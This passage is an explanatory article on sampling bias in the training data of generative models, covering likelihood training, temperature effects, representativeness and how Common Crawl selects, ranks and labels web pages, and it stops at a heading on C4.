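# Sampling bias in the training data of generative models

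## How a sample of text or images becomes a model's idea of what is typical

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound after training on a large collection of existing examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use generative models of language, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn written descriptions into pictures. Developers first train such a model on a *pretraining corpus*, a very large body of text or images, mostly from the web. The model learns regularities from the corpus, such as which words tend to follow which, what a kitchen usually looks like, and whether the nurse in a story is usually a woman. It uses these regularities to fill in whatever a prompt leaves open, such as the setting of a wedding picture when the user hasn't named a country.

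In every corpus, some people, places and languages are far more likely to be included than others. The terms statisticians developed to describe this problem in opinion surveys also apply to training data, with small changes. The *target population* is the set of people, places or texts that a user or developer wants a model's outputs to reflect. The *sampling frame* is the list or pool from which data can come, such as the pages that an automated crawler can reach by following links. An item's *inclusion probability* is the chance that it ends up in the training set, which is zero for anything outside the frame. *Sampling bias* is a systematic difference between the sample and the target population, caused by unequal inclusion probabilities.

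*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes the rule survey theory settled on, that a survey may pick some people at ten times the rate of others as long as the statistician knows each person's chance of being picked and can weight the answers to match. Nobody knows the equivalent chances for a web corpus. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, calls the usual practice passive data collection, in which developers take what some social system produces, and that system may not resemble the population they care about. For instance, the facts that appear in writing depend on what scientists choose to study and on who has internet access.

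Sampling bias is different from prejudice in the content. A perfectly random sample of everything ever printed in English would have no sampling bias but would contain a great deal of racism. A model trained only on a million polite, accurate articles about France would learn very little about Mali, even if none of them contained a slur against it. Developers address prejudice by removing or counterbalancing particular passages, and sampling bias by changing which sources they include.

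Whether a slant counts as sampling bias or as part of the content depends on the target population. Suppose newspapers report crimes by immigrants more readily than crimes by other people. A faithful sample of newspapers has no sampling bias if the goal is to model newspaper prose, even though the content is slanted. The same sample is biased if the goal is to model who commits crimes, because editors' choices gave crimes by immigrants a higher chance of being included.

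### What likelihood training copies

Pretraining adjusts a model until the examples in the corpus are as probable as possible under it, a procedure that statisticians call maximising likelihood. A language model works one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out what this penalty comes to on average:

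average penalty = D(p_sample ‖ p_model) + constant

p_sample is the distribution of the training data, and p_model is the model's distribution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions agree. The constant does not depend on the model, so the penalty falls only when p_model gets closer to p_sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes pretraining as density estimation, in which the finished model approximates the distribution of its training text.

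The population that a user has in mind appears nowhere in that formula. It reaches the model only through the inclusion probabilities. If an item x has the share p_population(x) in the target population and the chance π(x) of inclusion, then in expectation

p_sample(x) = p_population(x) × π(x) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to one. A model that has learned its sample perfectly has learned the population multiplied by the selection rule, and the data alone offer no way to separate the two.

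Real models only approximate their sample. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of training data. But the penalty does push a model to cover the whole range of the sample, including rare items. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes it as a coverage metric, because the penalty is heavy when a model gives almost no probability to something that occurs in the corpus. The same paper describes how errors build up over a long passage because the model continues from its own words, whereas in training it continued from real ones.

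A group of people can be described in many ways, so it matters whether the match holds for meanings as well as for tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question from base models, which have had only pretraining. They pooled the answers that meant the same thing, then compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The two figures agreed well when the models answered in a word or a sentence. They diverged when the models reasoned step by step first, and also in models that had been further trained on instructions and preferences. The questions covered trivia and arithmetic rather than how often women or Nigerians appear in stories, so the results support the likelihood argument only indirectly.

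Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested the link by changing only the training corpus. They ranked documents in DCLM, a filtered web corpus, by how far each one pulled the corpus's word frequencies away from those of seven benchmark tests. Then they trained models of 1.34 billion parameters from scratch, each on 70 billion tokens from a different portion of the ranking. Each stricter selection raised scores on the seven tests, in a nearly linear trend, but scores on four other tests showed no such trend. The selection moved the models towards the selected material without making them better in general.

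Most image generators train on a somewhat different objective that approximates likelihood, so the argument applies to them only approximately.

### A group of 20%, and what decoding does to it

Take an imaginary country where 20% of the people live in the capital, and suppose that a description of someone in the capital is ten times as likely to enter the corpus as a description of someone elsewhere. Out of every 100 people, the capital's 20 count ten times over and the other 80 count once. The capital's share of the sample is then

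(20 × 10) / (20 × 10 + 80 × 1) = 200 / 280 ≈ 71%

A model that has learned this sample exactly will, when asked for a story about "a person from this country", set it in the capital 71% of the time. That figure is the group's *overall share*, meaning how often the group appears when the prompt does not name it. The model can produce this result without making a mistake, and without any of the descriptions being prejudiced.

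The share can change again after training. A language model outputs only probabilities, and a separate step called decoding uses them to choose words. The main setting is the *temperature*. In the standard definition, given in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), the decoder divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, likely options gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and as T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely option approaches 100%.

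In the sample, the odds of the capital are 200 to 80, or 2.5 to 1, and a temperature of 0.5 squares them.

| Stage | Odds of the capital | Share of the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Training sample, and outputs at temperature 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Outputs at temperature 0.5 | 6.25 to 1 | 86% |
| Always the likeliest output | unlimited | 100% |

The two bottom rows show *amplification*, where a skew is larger in a model's outputs than in its training data. A low temperature favours the majority group in the sample, which may not be the group that selection favoured. If the capital had been only three times as likely to be included in the sample, it would have made up 43% of it, and a temperature of 0.5 would have cut that to 36%, closer to the true 20%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option, would have removed the capital from the stories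 altogether.

The example also assumes that a single token determines where the story takes place. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that lowering the temperature token by token differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole outputs, and this difference can change which group gains. Say the capital appears in one stock story with probability 0.4, and the rest of the country in three different stories with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole stories gives the capital 0.16 and the rest of the country 0.12 in total, so the capital's share rises to 57%. A decoder that picks the place first squares 0.4 and 0.6, and the capital's share falls to 31%. Sharpening whole outputs can therefore favor a group that the corpus describes in one standard way over a group it describes in many.

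The measured effect of lowering the temperature varies between studies. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), two language models answered survey questions at a range of temperatures, and at low settings their answers to several questions collapsed towards a single option. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, had the model Qwen2.5 write stories about people in 60 occupations. Women were the protagonists in 78.6% of the stories at temperature 1 and in 81.7% under greedy decoding, still well short of 100%. The overall share probably changed little because greedy decoding pushes each prompt towards its own majority, making protagonists reliably female in some occupations and reliably male in others.

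Che and colleagues found a much larger effect in diffusion language models, which start from a blank text and fill in its positions in a flexible order. One of these models, LLaDA, by default first keeps the words to which it gives the highest probability. In stories about a manager, the model put 66% of its probability on a woman, but the default decoder wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories. The decoding rule discards less probable words more often than it should and tends to produce male-leaning context before the first pronoun. An auditor who looked only at the finished stories would probably have blamed the training data.

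### Overall share and within-group accuracy

So far the prompt has left the group open. Once the prompt names a group, the measure that counts is *within-group accuracy*: how well the model depicts or serves that group. The two come apart in the formula for what a model produces. Adding over all groups g,

p(output) = Σ p(g) × p(output given g)

The overall share is p(g). When a user names the group in the prompt, the model no longer makes that choice, so p(g) no longer affects the result. For example, if the user asks for a story about someone outside the capital, the 71% no longer matters. But the user has to think of this every time, and Che and colleagues found that prompts meant to correct a gender skew can produce stories that comment on the protagonist's gender as if it were unusual.

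That leaves p(output given g), which the model learned from the same sample, possibly from too few examples. Kalai and colleagues showed that a base model should invent facts at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When few writers mention a town or a people, more of the facts about it appear only once, so a model should make up more about it, even when the prompt names it clearly.

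The examples of a group may also be a skewed sample of that group. Suppose that, in the imaginary country, a quarter of the people outside the capital live on a coast that tourists visit and the rest live inland, and that each coastal resident is nine times as likely as an inland resident to appear in the corpus. A prompt for someone outside the capital then yields a coastal resident 75% of the time instead of 25%. The user can specify "inland", but inland people also differ among themselves, so the examples of them may be skewed too, and each added word narrows the prompt to a smaller group with fewer examples.

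Raising the temperature does not fix this lack of variety. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared the variety of GPT-4's answers, when it stood in for members of particular demographic groups, with the variety of answers from real members. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 brought the variety of word sequences up to the human level but made the text incoherent, and GPT-4 still fell short on the other three measures. GPT-4 had undergone a lot of training after pretraining, so the corpus may not be the only cause of the sameness.

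### Why size does not help

Even a corpus of trillions of words cannot correct sampling bias in overall shares through size alone. The 71% in the example follows from the ten-to-one ratio, regardless of how many descriptions the corpus contains.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, put the point in a general form. For any sample from a finite population,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

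Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between that quantity and being in the sample; it is positive if high values are more likely to be included. The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every method of data collection, provided the recorded values are true. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, and closer still as the population grows, but self-selection does not.

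Meng illustrates this with the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people who reported that they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's voters were very slightly less inclined to say so. He then imagined pooling enough polls to cover 1% of eligible voters, around 2.3 million people. With f = 0.01 the square root is about 9.95, and in a close race σ is about 0.5, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has the same typical error (0.5/√400). An analyst who treated the 2.3 million self-selected respondents as a random sample would have quoted a margin of error of 0.06 points, when the correct figure was about 5.

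Even a small correlation can produce a large error. If the imaginary country's corpus covers 1% of the population, its error of 51 points corresponds to a ρ of 0.13. If it covers 0.01%, the same error requires a ρ of only 0.013. A developer cannot calculate ρ from the corpus alone, because ρ depends on how the included data differ from what was left out. Estimating it requires an outside benchmark, such as a census or an election result. Weighting the sample often reduces the error, but good weights require inclusion probabilities that nobody knows.

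A dataset's size matters when the dataset covers most of the population. Meng asked whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. If selection distorts both about equally, the administrative dataset is clearly more trustworthy, but Meng was less sure when it covered only 50%.

Machine learning researchers have adopted the identity. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) restates it as a warning that more data can mislead, and Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, apply it to the image collections that developers use to test vision systems. Their discussion also shows a limit of the analogy with surveys. An election has a known number of eligible voters, but they report 10 to the power of 400 as a conservative lower bound on the number of different photographs a camera could take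 at 1200 by 1200 pixels. The web has no agreed size either, because many sites generate pages on request, copies are widespread, and it is unclear whether to count pages, words or authors. Without a population size, f is undefined, and the identity cannot yield a number for a real corpus.

It also concerns averages, and Meng describes the extension to other quantities as an open problem. An overall share is an average (count 1 for each member of the group and 0 for everyone else), so the reasoning holds for shares in the corpus even if the numbers are missing. But a language model estimates a distribution of next words for every possible preceding text, and it can apply what it learns about one group to another.

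More data may well improve accuracy within a group. If a corpus grows tenfold with the same skew, a group with 2,000 passages now has 20,000, which gives the model more to learn from although the group's share is unchanged. The benefit depends on what the model is learning. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, cites an experiment in which the language model RoBERTa learned English irregular verbs from under 10 million tokens but still struggled with a rarer kind of grammatical rule after 30 billion. Nickel is more pessimistic about testing. Passively collected data concentrate on popular items, and he argues that collecting more such data is a prohibitively inefficient way to find out how a model performs on the rest.

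### Representative of what?

"Representative", the obvious requirement for a training corpus, has several conflicting meanings. When the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed sampling to his colleagues in 1895, as Chasalow and Levy recount, he promised an approximate miniature of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the term to the method instead of the sample. He considered a method representative if it allowed accurate conclusions about the whole population, even when the sample itself was lopsided. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found these and other senses in recent papers on AI datasets, including the assertion, with no reason given, that a dataset is representative.

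A miniature sample matches the population proportionally, so a group with 2% of the population gets 2% of the sample. If the match is good and the temperature is 1, the overall shares in the model's output will be right. However, no sample can match the population on every characteristic at once, because the combinations of characteristics soon outnumber the items in the sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention an attempt to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, that could balance only one attribute at a time because the subcategories had too few pictures.

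Coverage instead requires enough examples of every group, regardless of its size. A proportional sample of 10,000 photographs contains only 20 of a group that makes up 0.2% of the population, which may be too few to learn from. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five image classifiers on HAM10000, a standard set of skin-lesion photographs in which lighter skin reportedly outnumbers darker skin by about 20 to 1. That may be close to the ratio among the patients the pictures came from. On 167 new images from Bogotá, all five classifiers were worse at detecting malignant lesions on darker skin than on lighter skin. The test set is small, and these programs classify images rather than generate them. But all the patients compared were in the same Colombian set, so a difference between hospitals or cameras cannot easily explain the gap. The result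 shows that a model trained on a proportional sample can perform badly for a minority.

Training data that matches the population's proportions helps a model reproduce each group's overall share, while having enough varied examples of each group helps it depict that group accurately. These aims can conflict. If a group makes up 0.2% of the population but a tenth of the pictures in a corpus, the model will learn to draw that group well but will also draw it fifty times too often when the prompt doesn't specify a group. Survey statisticians avoid this conflict by oversampling small groups and then weighting them back down. To do this, they need to know each member's probability of being included in the sample, and those probabilities aren't known for web corpora.

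In a third usage, whether a sample is representative depends on its purpose. Meng argues that data quality exists only for a particular study, so the same dataset can be excellent for one question and useless for another. Rogers applies this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. She considers this text a perfectly good sample of what Reddit users read and share, but not a good basis for a general-purpose model of language. A faithful sample may not be desirable either. Rogers points out that most questions people ask in daily life are about the time and the weather, and a question-answering system trained on them in proportion would learn little of use.

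Even a very large training set is still a sample, and Rogers argues that it is a skewed one. An anonymous reviewer of her paper had objected that training sets were now so large that they were no longer samples: "they are the entire data universe". Rogers replied that this would be true only if the data included all human speech and writing. It doesn't, and she hopes it never will, since collecting everything anyone says would be wrong as well as impractical. The data are skewed at any size because people differ in their access to technology and in their power to defend their privacy and copyright, and because huge volumes of conversation are on closed platforms such as Facebook. She puts the burden of proof on those who use uncontrolled web data, who must argue either that these gaps are safe to ignore or that the benefits outweigh the risks.

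Her reply is about the reach of corpora, so their growth since 2021 does not weaken it. The reviewer's position holds only if the target population is the public web itself. Even then, the crawler would have to visit the whole public web, which Common Crawl, the main open archive of web pages, does not attempt.

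## Common Crawl: how the main open web archive selects pages

Common Crawl is a small California nonprofit that copies part of the web every month and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers and small companies the kind of data that only large search engines had. Its crawler opens web pages, saves their code and text, and collects their links. The November 2026 archive contains 2.2 billion pages. Developers normally combine several monthly archives and filter the result heavily before training on it.

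In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) examined 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. The number may be higher, since some developers disclosed too little to tell. Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the tokens in the corpus for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT.

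Current use is harder to establish. The leading companies publish little about their data, and Baack added in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work for Common Crawl, call it the foundation of most open and commercial pretraining datasets. Outsiders can't check this claim for commercial datasets, but it is easy to confirm for open ones, because the developers of FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, three widely used open corpora, all name Common Crawl as their source.

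### How an address gets onto the list

The crawler works from a database that held about 25 billion known addresses in 2023. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by the project's main crawl engineer, lists the sources of new addresses. About 4 billion are links sampled from the pages of the previous crawl. Another 4 billion or so come from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that websites publish for search engines. A further 1.5 billion come from a one-day crawl that starts at the home pages of 40 million sites, called *seeds*, and follows links outward for nine rounds. Common Crawl later described a larger set of seeds, made up of the home pages of the top 60 million sites and 3 million pages in 130 less-represented languages.

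The software draws up a fetch list from the database. A domain is a registered name, such as bbc.co.uk, together with everything under it. In Nagel's figures, the list had 4 billion addresses on 45 million domains, and the crawler fetched about 3 billion of them on 35 million domains. The rest failed because of errors, slow networks or refusals.

A page that nothing links to and no sitemap lists never enters the database, so its inclusion probability is zero. Pages behind a login are also left out, because the crawler has no accounts. Common Crawl also obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the parts that crawlers should not visit. Facebook has blocked the crawler for years, and many news publishers now block it to keep their work out of AI training.

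Some of these exclusions cover only part of a site and are easier to miss. Nagel shows the robots.txt file of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, which allows crawlers to access its articles but not readers' comments, so the archive omits the comments. Nagel also points out that the crawler cannot read the links on pages it is not allowed to open. If people share a small site mostly on Facebook, those links do not help the crawler find it.

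The crawler's location and language settings also affect what it collects. It runs from a data centre in Northern Virginia, and in 2023 its requests to every site listed English as the preferred language. Many multilingual sites respond by showing their English version or redirecting to it. The site is then in the sample, but a visitor from Lyon would have seen different text at the same address. Distance adds a smaller bias, since the crawler fetches pages from nearby sites faster. Fetching a page took an average of 882 milliseconds from a Canadian domain, 1,916 from an Iranian one and 1,954 from a Vietnamese one.

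### Harmonic centrality and the page budget

An average month's pages contained links to more than 25 billion different addresses in 2023, several times what the crawler could fetch. To choose among them, Common Crawl ranks domains by *harmonic centrality*, which measures how easily readers can reach a domain by following links from everywhere else:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the number of links in the shortest chain from y to x. A domain one link away from x adds 1 to x's score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on. A domain with no chain of links to x adds nothing.

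In an example web of five domains, a newspaper and a university each link to an encyclopedia, which links back to the university. A local radio station links to the newspaper, and a village association links to the radio station.

| Domain | Links needed to reach it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1 from newspaper, 1 from university, 2 from radio, 3 from village | 2.83 |
| University | 1 from encyclopedia, 2 from newspaper, 3 from radio, 4 from village | 2.08 |
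| Newspaper | 1 from radio, 2 from village | 1.50 |
| Radio station | 1 from village | 1.00 |
| Village association | no route | 0 |

The university and the newspaper have one incoming link each, but the university's link comes from the domain that all the others can reach. The village association scores zero because only incoming links count. A single link from the encyclopedia would raise its score to 2.33, above the university's.

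A domain's rank then limits how many of its addresses a crawl can include. In 2022, Common Crawl allowed up to 35 million addresses from each of the top domains and 1,000 from a domain ranked below 64 million or not seen before. Limits for domains in between followed a logarithmic scale. A low-ranked site with 50,000 pages could therefore have at most 2% of them in any one crawl. Most small sites have too few pages to reach the cap. They are affected more by whether the domain gets on the fetch list at all, which also depends on rank. Common Crawl reduces the effect of rank by giving extra points to pages it has never fetched or has not fetched for a long time.

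In *URL seeds?* (Allison and Nagel, 2024), an exchange on the project's mailing list, Nagel described the method as a stratified sample, with domains as the strata and centrality setting the sample size in each. Such a sample draws separately from each domain, and weighting it back to the true proportions requires knowing how many pages each domain has. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July why it usually doesn't know this for a website: some sites publish no sitemap, some sitemaps are wrong, and the crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change, so even the number of pages already held is hard to determine from a single crawl. The inclusion probabilities are therefore unknown, even though the budget for each domain is known.

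Baack argues that ranking by links makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive. The evidence comes from interviews and documents rather than a count of the missing sites, but the ranking formula also supports the argument. If a community's members write little online, or mostly link to one another, few short paths lead to its sites from the rest of the web, which lowers their rank.

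Ranking still helps keep out spam. In October 2017, the crawler collected 56 million pages from a cluster of spam sites, 1.5% of that month's crawl. The links on those pages led to 2.5 billion more subdomains. A crawler that simply followed links or chose addresses at random would soon collect mostly machine-generated junk. Nagel considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate than PageRank, Google's original measure, which gives more weight to links from important pages. Common Crawl's director at the time told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would be worse because it would include more low-ranked junk. That is probably true of the average low-ranked page, but the village association and the blender advertisement have the same rank, so the rule treats them the same way.

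### How much one crawl catches

Common Crawl's crawl engineer told Baack in 2023 that about half the addresses in each crawl had appeared in earlier ones. The share now looks higher. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages and 0.7 billion addresses that no previous crawl had visited, so about two thirds were repeats.

Repeats of this kind are useful for estimating what a crawl misses. Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them, throwing them back and seeing how many turn up in the next net. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) applied the idea to an archive of German academic websites. Suppose that each crawl catches a fraction c of a pool of pages, and that a fraction α of the pool survives from one year to the next. The share of one crawl that reappears in another crawl t years later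 is then

overlap = c × αᵗ

The fitted values were c = 0.46 and α = 0.73, so two crawls a year apart should share about 34% of their pages (0.46 × 0.73), and half of all pages disappear within about 2.2 years.

Paris and colleagues applied this method to Common Crawl, tracking domains instead of pages across 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. They estimated c and α twice, once from the overlap between pairs of crawls and once from how fast the total number of distinct domains grew as they added crawls. The two estimates would agree if every domain had the same chance of being captured, but they clearly differed. The overlaps suggested a stable, well-covered population, while the growth curve suggested much more turnover.

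The two agreed much more closely once the model divided the pool into a core and a shell. The core is about 40% of domains, which never disappear and which every crawl includes. The remaining 60% form the shell, whose domains come and go, and each crawl includes only some of them. Core domains therefore make up more than 40% of any single crawl. Some disagreement remained, probably because the shell isn't uniform either. So inclusion probabilities differ between domains as well as between pages, and the difference persists for years. A developer who combines many monthly archives will find the core in every one of them.

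Paris and colleagues estimate that each crawl covers about 78% of domains, but their model includes only domains that Common Crawl's rules keep eligible. It also counts a domain as covered even if the crawler took only one page from it. Common Crawl's link graph for June to August 2026, which includes domains known only from links, has 119.7 million domains. The August crawl has pages from 33.1 million, or 28%. Many of the others are surely dead, blocked or spam, so coverage of the useful web is higher than 28% but far below 78%.

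### Where the pages come from

Common Crawl keeps no record of who wrote a page or where. The nearest substitute is the top-level domain, the last part of a web address. Some of these belong to countries, such as .fr for France, and Common Crawl groups them by continent. The shares for 2026, which run to the March crawl, are:

| Top-level domains | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| .com and .net | 44.95% |
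| European countries | 29.70% |
| Asian countries | 8.89% |
| .org | 5.52% |
| South American countries | 2.97% |
| North American countries | 1.59% |
| Oceanian countries | 1.48% |
| .edu, .gov and .mil | 1.31% |
| African countries | 0.61% |
| Other | 2.99% |

Domain shares are a poor guide to where pages come from. North America's share is only 1.59% because American sites mostly use .com, which anyone in the world can register. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology and languages of websites, finds English on 67.5% of .com sites, so nearly a third are in other languages. More than half of the archive's pages are on domains that don't indicate a country.

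Country-code domains don't always show where a website is from. Burchell, a researcher at Common Crawl, examined a list of 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world and found that only about 15% used a country code. Among those, Montenegro's .me ranked surprisingly high because it also abbreviates "Middle East", and Tuvalu's .tv appeared because television channels use it. Searching the domain names for words like "masr" (Egypt) or "ksa" (Saudi Arabia) helped, but three quarters of the domains still had no identifiable country.

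The 0.61% figure for Africa is therefore an undercount of African pages. If African sites used country domains as rarely as Arabic ones do, the true share would be around 4%. This correction is crude because it treats domains as if they were pages. Even at 4%, Africa's share of pages would be far below its share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth.

The older figures in the same series show how much the selection rule affects a country's share of pages. Russia's .ru had 0.11% of pages in 2015 and 5.30% in 2017, and Japan's .jp went from 0.14% to 2.09%. Neither country's web can have grown so much in two years. Until 2015 Common Crawl chose its pages from a list donated by blekko, a search engine startup, and by 2017 it had switched to its own link ranking. Nobody had decided to leave out Russian domains, but a model trained on the 2015 archive would have had almost no data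 from them.

In 2023 the shares of .uk, .br and .au fell to less than half of their 2021 levels (.uk went from 2.38% to 0.77%), then recovered the next year. Many British, Brazilian and Australian sites are registered under two-part endings such as .co.uk and .com.br, so a plausible cause is a fault in how the software handled those endings. Developers who used that year's archives got less material from all three countries.

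### Languages, and how English the web is

Since August 2018, Common Crawl has used an automatic detector to label each page by language. In the July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.58% of pages, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). The English share has fallen from 46.64% in 2022.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares slightly earlier figures for each language's share of crawled pages with its share of the world's speakers. Dividing the page share by the speaker share shows how over- or underrepresented each language is in the crawl.

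| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has the most pages in the archive, but Japanese and German have more pages per speaker. Japanese has about twenty times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Wealth and early internet access explain only part of these differences, since Persian has slightly more pages than Arabic but far fewer speakers. The language detector also makes mistakes, and *M-GATE* (2026) warns that it probably undercounts languages written in non-Latin scripts, which would exaggerate some of these gaps.

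Common Crawl acknowledges a bias towards English. One of Nagel's slides is headed "Reasons why English Content is potentially overrepresented", and a later Common Crawl post is more definite: "our data has always been biased towards English content". This bias is relative to the web, not to the world's population, and it is hard to measure because there is no agreed figure for how much of the web is in English.

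W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026. *www state of multilingualism*, from the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI), puts it at 20.08% of web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19.04%. The crawl has rather less English than the web if W3Techs is right, but twice as much if OBDILCI is.

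One of the two counts websites and the other counts pages. A website can have a few pages or millions, so a share of sites need not match a share of pages. They also differ in which sites they cover. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB* objects that W3Techs generalises from the million most visited sites to a web of more than 200 million, and that the biggest languages, especially English, are overrepresented among popular sites.

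OBDILCI's own figures suggest that this objection matters less for English than it might seem. For the million most visited sites alone, OBDILCI puts English at 21.77%, hardly more than on the whole web. Limiting the count to those sites cuts Chinese from 19.04% to 2.77% but barely changes the gap over English.

Most of that gap probably comes from sites in several languages. In a hypothetical set of ten websites, five open in English and five in other languages. Three of the English sites also offer versions in four more languages each. A survey that assigns each site one language puts English at 50%. A survey that counts every language version finds 22 versions, five of them English, or 23%. These shares are close to the two published figures. Both methods are valid, but the second can overstate the presence of smaller languages if a "version" is only a translated front page.

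In W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English rises to 63.6% in January 2022 and falls to 49.3% by January 2025, while German goes from 2.0% to 5.6%. OBDILCI notes that W3Techs used a list of ten million sites from the company Alexa until that list ended in 2022. A change of list is a more likely cause of the swing than a sudden decline in English.

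Common Crawl's own figure of 40.58% is the useful one for someone training a model, because it describes pages that are in the archive. It is a share of pages, not words, and some pages are much longer than others. The outside estimates matter only for deciding what the archive should contain, and they support corrections in opposite directions.

### Donated seeds

Skrenta (2026), Common Crawl's executive director, writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should be "representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. Since October 2024, the organisation has invited speakers of languages other than English to suggest starting points for its crawler. By September 2025, it had received 266 contributions from 67 people and added just over 4,700 addresses (Common Crawl, 2025). One good starting point can lead the crawler to many pages, but these addresses are a tiny addition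 to a list of 60 million sites.

The largest donated list described so far, which Burchell analysed, came from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Over four months, ten native Arabic speakers from across the region each judged 3,000 domains, reading about 20 articles per domain. GPT-4o rated the same domains. Burchell dropped every domain that the human annotators had marked as low quality or worse, that GPT-4o had rejected, or that seemed unreachable. That left 19,001 domains. Another 801 had no Arabic in their recent pages, so 18,200 will go to the crawler as seeds.

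Only 46% of the 19,001 domains, all of which had passed a human quality check, appeared in any of the three most recent crawls. Some of the missing sites must have gone offline since the annotators read them, but the result is consistent with there being a group of domains that the crawler captures only occasionally.

The list is also limited to sites the crawler had already found, because the institute drew its 30,000 domains from 80 earlier Common Crawl archives. Using them as seeds should raise the inclusion probability of good Arabic sites that have fallen in the ranking. It doesn't directly help Arabic sites that Common Crawl has never found, though the crawler may reach some by following links from the donated domains. The quality check is also a selection rule, and it reflects a language model's judgments of quality.

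### Pages that language models wrote

While Common Crawl tries to reach more of the web, AI is producing a growing amount of the web's text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated, by language, how many pages in the archive contain text that AI wrote or edited. It found such text more often on English-only pages than on bilingual pages, and the difference grew from 2.2 percentage points in February 2023 to 10.1 in January 2025 and 12.7 in August 2026. Taken at face value, the last figure means that at least 12.7% of the English-only pages contained such text, and presumably more, since some bilingual pages did too.

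Estimates like these depend on software that guesses whether a machine wrote a passage, and it errs in both directions. If the detector recognises a fraction s of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the detector flags 20% of pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The true share of AI pages is then 20% if it recognises 90% of them, but 31% if it recognises only 60%. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of s, the share of AI pages the detector recognises, and that estimate is weak for languages other than English. The researchers could calibrate it in only some languages, and they used text from 2023 models. If newer models are harder to detect, the non-English figures are too low, and part of English's apparent lead may come from the detector.

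AI text changes the population of pages that the crawler samples, even if the selection rule stays the same. In the imaginary country described earlier, the capital has 20% of the people but 71% of the training sample. If a model trained on that sample generates a tenth of the country's pages, the capital's share of all pages rises from 20% to 25%, and the same ten-to-one selection raises its share of the next sample to 77%. The real effect could be smaller, because new sites full of generated text attract few links and so rank low. It could also be larger, if well-linked sites that the crawler visits every month start publishing AI text.

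## C4 and its successors: removing pages by word lists and toxicity scores

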